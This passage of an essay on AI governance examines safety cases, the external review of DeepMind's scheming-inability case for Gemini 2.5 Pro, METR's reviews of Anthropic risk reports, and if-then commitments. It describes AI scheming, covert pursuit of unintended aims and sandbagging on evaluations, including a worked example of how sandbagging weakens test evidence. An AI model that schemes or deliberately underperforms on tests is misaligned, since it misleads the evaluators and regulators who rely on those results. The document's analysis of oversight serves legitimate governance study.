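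Feakins and colleagues also found technical faults. In one published example, a claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Another group proposed turning successful safety arguments into hard standards, which would bring back the fixed rules that safety cases were supposed to replace.

Feakins and colleagues argue that the reason to use safety cases in AI is their record in other industries, and that this reason disappears if AI researchers don't use the same methods. But there is little evidence of that record. Buhl and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Habli and others on this point, and the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case were aerospace engineers working in the tradition that Feakins and colleagues recommend. Their complaint about timing also applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues,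 who mention that in some fields developers start a safety case before they build anything.

It is also hard to treat a model like an engine because AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do to a model's behaviour, whereas an engineer can usually say how a design change will affect an engine's strength. A safety case begun before training would therefore contain a fuller record of decisions, but it might not give much better grounds for confidence. Feakins and colleagues think the older lessons apply even though the technology is new. Their list of the usual steps in risk management includes setting an acceptable level of risk, as well as finding and controlling hazards. Engineers in an industry with an established regulator can often look that level up, but those at AI companies mostly can't.

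### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the required abilities.

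*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

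The team used a method called Assurance 2.0, which aims for a safety case that leaves no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Reviewers search for "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt a claim, and assemble the strongest into counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate. To offset the developer's tendency to confirm its own beliefs, the team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which nobody had done for the Nimrod.

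The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Some of the gaps they found, such as the missing description of where in Google the model would be used and who would oversee it, would matter much less in a research paper.

### What counts as severe harm

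DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm". In another 2025 paper, DeepMind had described it as incidents consequential enough to "significantly harm humanity", and said that deciding whether a given harm was severe was "the purview of society", not of DeepMind. Barrett and colleagues replied that society has reached no consensus, so DeepMind had to say what scale of harm its case covered or no outsider could check it. They defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

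DeepMind had stated the decisionist principle correctly, but leaving "severe harm" undefined did not hand the choice to society, because DeepMind still argued that its model could not cause such harm. Either its researchers had a scale of harm in mind and had made the choice without disclosing it, or they had none and their conclusion had no definite meaning. A panel would be in the same position if it declared a sweetener "safe" and told the minister to work out what the word meant.

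The reviewers were asking for less than DeepMind seems to have feared. A developer that defines severe harm as "at least 100 deaths" is telling readers what it tested for, not claiming the right to decide that 99 deaths would be acceptable. A parliament that preferred a threshold of ten could ask the developer to redo the work.

The definition also affects the factual argument. One of DeepMind's premises was that people who work under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It inferred that an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues offered two accidents as counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four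 million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

Only the first of these was severe by the reviewers' own definition, and probably neither was by OpenAI's, which has a much higher threshold. Whether history refutes DeepMind's premise therefore depends partly on a numerical threshold that nobody with public authority had chosen. The reviewers had no better mandate than DeepMind to choose it, but they published their figures and gave a rationale, so readers who disagree can see what a different threshold would change.

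### How much the tests showed

Barrett and colleagues then weighed DeepMind's test results. A result supports a claim to the extent that it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini was less capable of stealth than top humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that this was also true in real use. They reached similar conclusions about its situational awareness.

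One reason for doubt was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. As an invented example, suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without it would fail the test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failed test lowers the probability that it has the ability to about 0.6%. If sandbagging raises that failure rate to 50%, the same result lowers the probability only to about 5.5%. A regulator with a 1% cut-off would allow the model to be released in the first case and restrict it in the second. The reviewers declined to give figures of this kind for Gemini because they thought the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

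DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own argument but said the argument would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues took this to mean DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but they found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable. The people who wrote the analysis thus seem to have decided in passing that the risks were acceptable, which was the decision-maker's job.

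The review is better evidence about the published argument than about Gemini, since DeepMind may hold documents that would answer some of the objections. The reviewers also concluded that their method worked well, but this calls for caution because one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to invent it. They admit that one part of the method, the weighing of the evidence, produced results that "were not directly useful". They write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for what was missing before spending more time on it.

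### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has had closer contact with a developer. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which resemble safety cases. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) consists largely of eight numbered claims, a core argument and a list of limitations. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The section also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the assessment.

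Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this section for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

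The reasons for judging the risk low matter more here than the judgment itself, because a risk that is low thanks to good safeguards may stay low when the next model arrives, while one that is low because the models can't do much harm will rise as Anthropic improves them. Barrett and colleagues raised the same problem about DeepMind, whose safety argument relied on its models lacking certain abilities, many of which the company was working to give them. A minister could truthfully announce that independent reviewers agreed the risk was low without mentioning their reasons, which she would need in order to decide what to do next.

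METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on the report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but could do little to check whether Anthropic had described its systems accurately.

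Earlier reviews had led to more exchange between METR and Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from automated research, and again published a second review that took account of planned changes. Both times, METR listed the differences between its two reviews.

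Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and it gave up any veto over publishing their risk analysis, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in a Japanese online newspaper. But in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

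The officials who edited SEAC's draft on beef removed its warnings, while Anthropic kept METR's conclusions but removed much of the material supporting them. Anthropic's approach is better because readers know that something is missing. But they have to take METR's word for what the missing material showed, which is the difficulty Holst and Molander describe for anyone who relies on experts. METR can at least show that it disagrees with Anthropic on some points. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, METR accepted that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

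The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that outsiders can properly audit such claims yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. If she is right, METR's staff are giving expert opinions, which may be valuable but need more explanation than an auditor's signature does.

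### Whose objective?

The five questions give these answers for the original proposal and the two examples.

| Question | Buhl and colleagues | DeepMind's safety case | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses which harms count? | The developer, or a regulator that has set requirements | Society, according to DeepMind, but the term stayed undefined until reviewers supplied figures | Anthropic |
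| Who establishes the facts? | The developer and outside experts, subject to review | DeepMind, with six outsiders checking the published argument | Anthropic, with METR checking |
| Who sets acceptable risk? | Whoever sets the objective, though experts draw the red lines | Apparently DeepMind, without a figure | Anthropic's leaders |
| May the decision-maker decline the advice? | Yes, since the case only informs the decision | Unclear, because DeepMind did not say what decision the case supported | Yes |
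| Can political judgement reopen the question? | Possible if a regulator decides | No political body took part | METR and Anthropic exchanged drafts, but no political body took part |

All three are mostly decisionist in form, because experts prepare an assessment for somebody else to use. The exchange between METR and Anthropic looks more pragmatic, but both sides were experts discussing whether an argument was good enough, and Anthropic also decided what to do with the models. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a political choice would most naturally be made when setting the objective. They used a sample number for the objective, DeepMind left it vague, and Anthropic's leaders made the choice for their own company.

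A politician can use a safety case whose objective she did not set if the developer states the objective as a condition, as Betz recommends for disputed assumptions. A developer could write that if a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people is acceptable, then its model qualifies. A minister who thinks the limit should be 1 in a billion can accept the findings and ask whether the model would also meet her limit. Often the developer could not answer immediately, because experts would have to move the red lines and evaluators would need finer tests, which might not exist. If they didn't, she would learn that no available evidence could satisfy her, and would have to choose between relaxing her standard and keeping the model off the market. This would be a pragmatic exchange, and it could start from a number the company made up, but a term like "severe harm" would have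 to be defined first.

A politician would need more than the safety case. Its author is arguing for one option, usually the release of a product, and so resembles Pielke's issue advocate. This isn't underhand, since everyone knows that the developer is making a case, but the politician should also hear the opposing one. Counter-cases like those Barrett and colleagues wrote can provide it with little effort. Somebody should also tell her what would happen under other options, such as releasing the model only to hospitals and universities. A safety case also covers only risk. A developer who meets the objective has shown that the model is no more dangerous than the limit allows, but the politician still has to decide whether the benefits are worth even that much danger.

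In the DeepMind and Anthropic examples, politicians could read about the risk only after the company had decided how much of it to accept. A legislature could change this without first agreeing on an acceptable level of risk. It could require every developer to define the harms its safety case covers and the likelihood of harm it will accept, and to publish both before releasing the model. The company would still choose the figure, but "society" would have something definite to object to.

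## If-then commitments

By the time a company writes a safety case, it has usually paid for the model and hopes to release it. An if-then commitment moves the decision earlier, when the dangerous model doesn't exist yet and less money depends on the answer. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which called for AI companies to make such commitments as a stopgap until governments had finished writing regulations.

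Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest account of if-then commitments in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank where he was then a visiting scholar. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies".

### Karnofsky's worked example

The "if" in Karnofsky's example is a **tripwire capability**, his term for an ability that triggers costly safeguards. A model has the capability in this example if it can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of causing a catastrophe. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

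The "then" requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not release or keep the model, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

Ideally, evaluators would give the model to a group of novices, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless germ. A human expert could stand in for a future model and advise novices by text message, which would show where advice helps most. The cheapest substitute, and the most common in 2024, was a set of questions about biology or chemistry. A model that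 does badly on them probably can't replace an expert, but one that does well may still be of little use in a laboratory.

These substitutes are easier than the real task, so improving models will pass many of them before they become dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. He thinks that if a model passes one, developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the tripwire capability, since no harder test is practical.

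He also wants a safety margin, so that safeguards are due when a model gets close to the tripwire. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required new tests each time the effective computing power behind its models grew fourfold. The company aimed for a sixfold margin, so that a model would not cross the real threshold between tests.

A footnote explains "substantial chance" as, for instance, more than 10%, which works as a limit on acceptable risk. In the crude model of biological attacks used earlier, an AI model that raised the group's chance of success by nine percentage points would fall just short of Karnofsky's tripwire. But it would add 9 in 1,000 to the yearly risk of an attack that kills 1,000 people, which is 9,000 times the sample limit of 1 in a million. The safety margin might catch this AI model, but it is meant to allow for errors in testing and can't make up for a badly chosen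 limit.

Experts should have some say in the limit, because they know what tests can detect. A trial with 50 novices would produce five successes on average if the true chance were 10%, and two or three if it were 5%, so the trial could easily fail to distinguish the two. A 1% limit would be even harder to test. But the people at risk have no reason to accept a 10% limit just because evaluators can measure it. Evaluators should explain what each limit would imply, and someone accountable to the public should choose one.

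Karnofsky seems to partly agree. He writes that actors can adjust his illustrative figures to their own tolerance for risk, and that the public's input will matter because deciding which catastrophes justify costly safeguards involves value judgements. For now, though, the actor is usually a company. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, which is another reason to want someone else to confirm the number.

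### Agreeing before the danger arrives

The central argument for if-then commitments is that people who disagree about when danger will come can still agree now on what to do if it comes. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made this argument first. It argues that people who want a moratorium should support such a policy because they expect it to stop development soon, and that people who think it is too early to worry should support it because they expect it to change little.

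An example with invented figures shows why this can work. Suppose that if the capability arrives, safeguards will prevent $100 billion of expected harm and cost $10 billion, including the cost of delay. The commitment is then worth $90 billion times the chance that the capability arrives. That is $72 billion to somebody who puts the chance at 80% and $0.9 billion to somebody who puts it at 1%. Both should sign, because their disagreement about timing affects only the size of the gain.

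But they may also disagree about costs and benefits. Someone who thinks the delay would hold back medicines worth $200 billion should refuse to sign, however soon she expects the capability. The Carnegie Endowment primer sets this problem aside by provisionally assuming that the benefits of some version of the commitment outweigh its costs. Karnofsky addresses it in his later paper. He says safeguards should in principle prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of any delay to useful applications, and he calls this a high bar. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial likelihood of doing more than $10 billion. His estimates were rough, and he thought the case was probably weaker for hacking than for some of the other threats. A sceptic could agree with him about timing and still reject several of his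 tripwires.

Inaccurate tests can also break the agreement. Suppose a test gives a false alarm one time in ten when a model lacks the capability. The person who thinks the capability has only a 1% chance of arriving then expects to lose about $1 billion to false alarms, which turns her gain of $0.9 billion into a small loss. The false alarms make little difference to the more worried person. A wider safety margin reassures the more worried person, but it also makes false alarms more likely, which gives the other more reason to reject the agreement. METR acknowledged in a parenthesis that accuracy matters, saying it expected its policies to halt development in the right cases "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

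A further difficulty is who bears the burden of proof. "If a model has capability X" can mean that safeguards are required once tests show that the model has the capability, or that they are required unless the developer shows that it does not. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a dispute between these positions. Luca Righetti, who studies evaluations, wants tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil argue that developers should have to provide affirmative evidence of safety.

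The choice between these rules matters because a model can remain between the two standards for a long time. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards against the misuse of its models for weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single "risk line". Two people who had signed the same commitment assuming different rules of proof would have found in those months that they had agreed to different things.

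The argument also appeals less to people who think the danger may arrive before any test can detect it. Karnofsky partly shared this worry. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause, backed by regulation. He supported conditional commitments as a compromise that more people might accept, and pointed out that people can agree on some conditions for a pause without agreeing that they are the only ones. Miotti and Wasil thought the compromise was too weak, because voluntary commitments would let companies keep racing.

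People who disagree mainly about timing therefore seem able to agree on a commitment in advance, but they must also share a rough view of the downsides, trust the tests and settle who has to prove what. Those questions involve value judgements, and postponing the consequences doesn't answer them.

### Who does what, and in what order

Karnofsky's primer divides the work among four groups. Specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity propose tripwires and tests. Companies adopt commitments and revise them as they learn. Government AI safety institutes publish non-binding advice, which may ask for more than companies have volunteered. Policymakers first encourage this work, for example through hearings and letters, and legislate once commitments "have proven practical to implement". In 2024 he thought that might take as little as about two years.

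In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) explains why commitments should come before laws by comparing them to an early version of a software product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. Companies can revise a policy many times, but every change to a law means another political battle. In the meantime, he suggests options such as laws that require companies to publish their risk practices but let them decide the details, and public institutes that advise companies but can't give them orders. This partly resembles the pragmatic account, because people learn what the rules should be by trying them. But companies and specialists would do most of the learning, and they would also be revising how much risk to run.

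Karnofsky also wrote in the primer that AI developers should be "regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves". This is in tension with the order he proposes, because legislators who wait for companies to show what is practical will find it hard to require anything no company has chosen to try.

The two ideas are compatible if companies develop the method and legislators set the standard. For example, a company might work out how to measure the share of dangerous requests that get past its filters and accept a rate of one in 100. A legislature could adopt the measurement but require one in 10,000. In 2023, Karnofsky expected something like this. He thought legislators would treat the companies' policies as a minimum, at least if there was strong public support for regulation.

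By 2026 he was less hopeful. He reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that policymakers cared a great deal about which safety practices were feasible without unduly slowing the industry, and that they would find it much easier to require what developers already did. This is one participant's impression, and the laws that have adopted the if-then form are better evidence. But if he is right, what developers already do could easily become the most that the law requires.

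Karnofsky thinks the framework works best for a small number of large disasters that people can prevent in advance, and poorly for harms that build up from many small incidents. He doubts, for instance, that AI-assisted fraud would justify a tripwire, because banks might respond to early cases before the damage grew too large. This limit is sensible, but a government that relied on if-then commitments alone would neglect harms that build up gradually, perhaps without ever having decided that they mattered less.

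### Two readings of a promise made in advance

A promise to act on a future test result can fit either the decisionist or the technocratic account. On the decisionist reading, a political body binds itself by choosing the capability, the risk it will tolerate and the consequence, and experts later report whether a model meets the condition. Congress bound itself this way with the Delaney clause. On the technocratic reading, experts write the rule, and officials carry out the consequence when a test result triggers it. Either way, an observer on the day would see evaluators report a result and the release stop.

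Bengio and colleagues give some support to each reading. They want policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones" and relax if progress slows, which sounds technocratic. But they also write that governments "set risk thresholds" and employ experts to check companies' safety cases, so a political body would choose the limit. They favor automatic rules because they think governments need to be ready for sudden progress, whose timing is disputed. That supports making the political choice early, but it doesn't require experts to make that choice. They do not say who could suspend a rule after a model had triggered it.

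Karnofsky's papers are closer to the decisionist reading. In them, specialists and institutes propose and advise, while companies and legislators decide what to adopt. He expects judgements about risk tolerance to play a large part in those decisions. The main evidence for a technocratic reading is how he chose his six candidate tripwires, which cover basic and advanced chemical and biological weapons, two kinds of hacking, persuasion and automated AI research. He drew them up after talking to company teams, government safety institutes and specialist consultants, without involving the public. But he offered them as a sketch, and a proposal from experts is technocratic only if nobody else may reject it.

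Karnofsky's tripwire for persuasion is closer to the pragmatic account. A model would reach it by becoming dramatically more cost-effective than professional campaigners at changing people's votes or views. He doesn't say in advance what should follow. Developers might restrict political uses, or allow them widely so that people who break the rules gain no advantage. Reaching the tripwire would lead to a closer review of the model's abilities and likely effects, and people could also use that review to reconsider what they wanted to protect.

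The treaty Scholefield and colleagues propose is the most technocratic of these schemes. Governments would choose whether to sign, but AI safety institutes would then decide how much risk was acceptable. The institutes would set and revise a threshold of computing power above which a model needs close oversight, and would judge whether a model above it posed an unacceptable risk. If they decided that it did, the signatories "should ensure its development is paused".

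| Question | Karnofsky | Bengio and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses which harms count? | Experts propose, and companies or legislators adopt | Not settled | The treaty covers malicious use, loss of control and other malfunctions |
| Who establishes the facts? | Companies at first, with outside auditors later | Developers, with government experts and auditors checking | Safety institutes or other public bodies |
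| Who sets acceptable risk? | Whoever makes the commitment, with public input | Governments | Safety institutes |
| May the decision-maker decline the advice? | Companies can revise their promises, but the position under a law is not settled | Not settled once a rule has triggered | No |
| Can political judgement reopen the question? | Yes, when legislators write stricter rules | Not settled | Institutes can revise the threshold, but politicians have no stated role |

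Somebody has to interpret a test result before it can trigger a commitment. GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure at Anthropic, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A rule that looks automatic can therefore leave much to the judgement of whoever interprets the results, and companies' records show how they have used that judgement.

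People bind themselves in advance because they distrust what they will want later, when a profitable model is ready, but by then they may also know more. METR expects the ability to help with biological weapons to arrive alongside very useful abilities in medical research, and a legislature that saw both might reasonably want different safeguards from the ones it chose years before. A law could allow for this by making the safeguards take effect at once and letting the legislature lift them only by a public vote, so that the safeguards stay in place by default and identifiable politicians are responsible for lifting them.

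### The escape clause

Anthropic's objection to pausing while others continue applies to any company's if-then commitment. If a less careful rival's model gives the same advice on weapons, the company's safeguards prevent little harm, and most of the $100 billion benefit in the earlier example disappears.

METR therefore suggested an exception. A developer might continue if it believed that the risks from other developers' progress were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including campaigning intensively for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

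Karnofsky's primer gives a shorter version, in which a company could drop its commitments if a competitor that did not follow them was close to building more capable models. He put fuller wording from METR in a note. Under that wording, the company still decides how much danger to accept, but it has to admit this and ask the government to restrain the whole industry. The shorter version only requires the company to point to a competitor, so it leaves out the admission, which is the part most useful to politicians.

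By 2026 Karnofsky no longer expected the admission to work. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if a company used the clause in a political climate like that year's, nobody would be alarmed, because the company could not prove that the risk was high. Other developers would conclude that they could scrap their own commitments whenever it was convenient. He also thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, the exception would nearly always apply, and a company that promised to stop would have to do so only if everybody else did. Karnofsky led the revision in which Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, and he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies.

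These problems are less serious for laws than for voluntary promises. A law binds every company in a country, so none of them falls behind a domestic rival by obeying it. It doesn't bind foreign rivals, however, and Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty they propose would need both the United States and China to be effective. A legislature might want an escape clause because of those foreign rivals. But whether another country's progress justifies risking catastrophe is a political question, and on the decisionist account a company has no authority to answer it for everyone else.

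### Promises nobody made

Some people who want a pause have applied if-then commitments retroactively. They ask what conditions for stopping AI development somebody might have written down in 2020. One likely condition is that a model behaves in a way that looks deceptive, or pretends to share its developers' aims. They argue that models have since met such conditions or come close, so companies should now do what they would have promised then and pause until AI safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place.

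The danger described above is real. An if-then commitment protects people only if its condition stays fixed as models get close to meeting it, and abilities that once would have alarmed people can come to seem normal. But nobody made the promise, so nobody can establish what it would have contained. Anyone who reconstructs it today already knows which conditions have been met and can choose those.

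A condition may also turn out to be a poor sign of danger. Suppose a minister promised to ban any sweetener that gave rats tumours, and toxicologists then found that the tumours came from a reaction that doesn't happen in people. Banning the sweetener would then protect nobody. Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment primer that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

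A company that drops a condition may have learned that it was unnecessary, or may just want to release its model. Outsiders could more easily tell which if the company had explained in its original commitment why each condition mattered and what evidence would justify dropping it. They could then judge the decision against those reasons.

Under the retroactive argument, AI safety researchers also decide when the pause should end, with no input from politicians. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2023 that there was no consensus on how to manage extreme risks from AI. If that is still true, a pause that lasts until researchers agree could go on for a very long time, whatever voters thought.

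## What safety researchers say about their influence on politics

The proposals describe what politicians should do with expert advice, but say little about why politicians would take it. AI safety researchers and campaigners discuss this more openly among themselves, often on online forums, when they argue about where to put their effort. How they explain disagreement is a clue to the theory of advice they hold, as it was for the officials in the trade disputes. But most people who post about politics on these forums think the field is getting politics wrong, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree.

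### The missing conversation

In 2026 the head of a small European think tank argued on such forums that the main obstacle to AI safety is now a lack of political will rather than a lack of research. He said governments could already require many cheap measures but don't because policymakers are worried about the wrong risks. He thought this was mainly because nobody had talked to them seriously about catastrophe, though he acknowledged that a few had had that conversation and remained unconvinced.

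His main evidence was two years of meetings with officials. He also disclosed that his organisation does this kind of work, so he would gain if funders agreed with him.

One of his figures came from the written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on governing AI. He searched all 1,534 for exact words and found "takeover" in one. A reader objected that people can discuss the danger without using the word, and had an AI model check every submission. It found 108 (7%) that raised loss of control over AI or something similar. The think tank's head then used another model to review 64 submissions about AI systems pursuing their own goals, and counted about nine (0.6% of all submissions) that mentioned extinction or humanity permanently losing power. The share of submissions that mention the danger is therefore 0.07%, 0.6% or 7%, depending on what counts as a mention. The tumour counts in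 Douglas's dioxin case likewise depended on what the pathologists decided to count.

All three counts are low, but a submission is weak evidence of what its authors believe. He described a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" for AI. The submission named no specific risk because the organisations feared that officials would dismiss it if they disagreed with a risk it named. Southwood did something similar when he left out a ban on cattle brains. If such omissions are common, policymakers haven't heard about catastrophe partly because the people who worry about it decided not to mention it.

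His other figure, about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, came from *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts by an advocate at the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress. The advocate used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, sorted people mostly by job title, and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States. He left out his own ten colleagues because their organisation was running out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He kept the list of names private, which makes the count hard to check, though he thought anyone could repeat it in a few hours. Even an exact ratio wouldn't show that there are too few advocates, because that depends on what another advocate would achieve.

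### The deficit model

*Communication Gap* describes the **deficit model** of science communication as the assumption that non-specialists would agree with experts if they understood the facts. According to *Mapping mental models of science communication*, the model goes back to the science education of the 1960s, and some of its key assumptions lack empirical support. Knowing more about a scientific issue may have no effect on people's opinions, or may polarise them.

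Climate change is the usual counter-example to the deficit model. In an October 2009 survey described in *Communication Gap*, 75% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans saw solid evidence that the earth had been warming, despite scientists' sustained efforts to explain it. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet attributed the gap to each side's choice of news outlets that affirmed its values. Many scientists still seem to hold the deficit model. *Scientists' deficit perception of the public impedes their behavioral intentions* cites research in which scientists' main aims in talking to the public were to inform people and defend science from misinformation, while building trust ranked near the bottom.

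The model also assumes that experts have nothing to learn from the exchange. *Constructing the public in public perceptions research* quotes a phrase that describes the public as "deficient" and science as "sufficient". This assumption conflicts with the pragmatic account. The model fits the technocratic account well, because if the facts determine the right policy, ignorance is the obvious explanation for choosing another one. But someone can believe that ministers are entitled to decide even if they are badly informed.

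The argument about political will relies on the deficit model in places. Its author expects policymakers who understood powerful AI to act much more rationally. He also says his disagreement with one well-known critic of early regulation comes down to the critic's lower estimate of the chance of disaster. But he describes the critic as also wanting more confidence before the government intervenes, because the critic expects it to write bad laws that are hard to undo. In the cut-off formula, they disagree about both *p*, the probability of danger, and *A*, the harm from a false alarm. A briefing on AI could change the critic's estimate of *p*, but he wouldn't learn from it how well governments write laws.

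Elsewhere the author rejects the model. He cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing. When Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with alarming hacking skills, officials asked him whether it was just hype. He therefore wants policymakers to hear the same message many times from people who seem independent of one another, and he wants AI safety groups to agree on a few shared demands.

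This may be good campaigning, but it makes agreement among experts a less reliable guide for a minister. She could still rely on their agreement if the groups coordinated only their policy demands and each reported its own view of the evidence.

Several people who replied to him thought he had misjudged what moves politicians. A professional policy advocate wrote that American policymakers care about votes and money, so it would be very hard to convince them to adopt a policy that neither voters nor donors wanted. Another reader made a similar point about re-election. He answered that public opinion affects decision-makers too loosely and slowly to matter in the time available. A third reader objected that legislating about hypothetical dangers is bad practice, because such laws usually miss the problem that eventually arises. This objection is about when legislatures should act on uncertain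 evidence, so more information about AI would not necessarily answer it.

Critics of the deficit model have mostly studied the public, and their findings may not apply to ministers. Most people have heard of climate change, whereas an official who has never had a briefing on AI may not know what researchers fear. Observing what officials do after a briefing would help test this. A forum post from 2025, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, cites a "33% conversion rate" from talking to politicians about the risk of extinction. The rate is high, but there was no comparison group, and politicians who agree to such a meeting may already be sympathetic. It is also much easier for a politician to take a risk seriously in front of a campaigner than to vote for a law.

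### An hour a year

*An Activist View of AI Governance* gives a more realistic picture of politicians. It argues that good technical ideas spread by themselves because AI developers want reliable products, but that good policy ideas do not. It treats the field's influence as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so even a good idea has no influence if nobody promotes it to politicians.

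He illustrates the problem with an imaginary congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas. That leaves 500 hours for technology. If technology includes 20 topics and each topic has 25 competing proposals, the staffer has one hour a year for each proposal, and interruptions reduce this to perhaps 20 or 30 minutes. Most staffers have no technical training, so many will give up on an AI proposal halfway through.

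In this picture, politicians also have reasons other than ignorance not to support safety bills. They prefer to back bills that are likely to pass, and they avoid fights with executives who are better known and more popular than they are. In 2024, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists. A senator could fully understand the danger and still decide that supporting a safety bill would use up influence she needs for something else.

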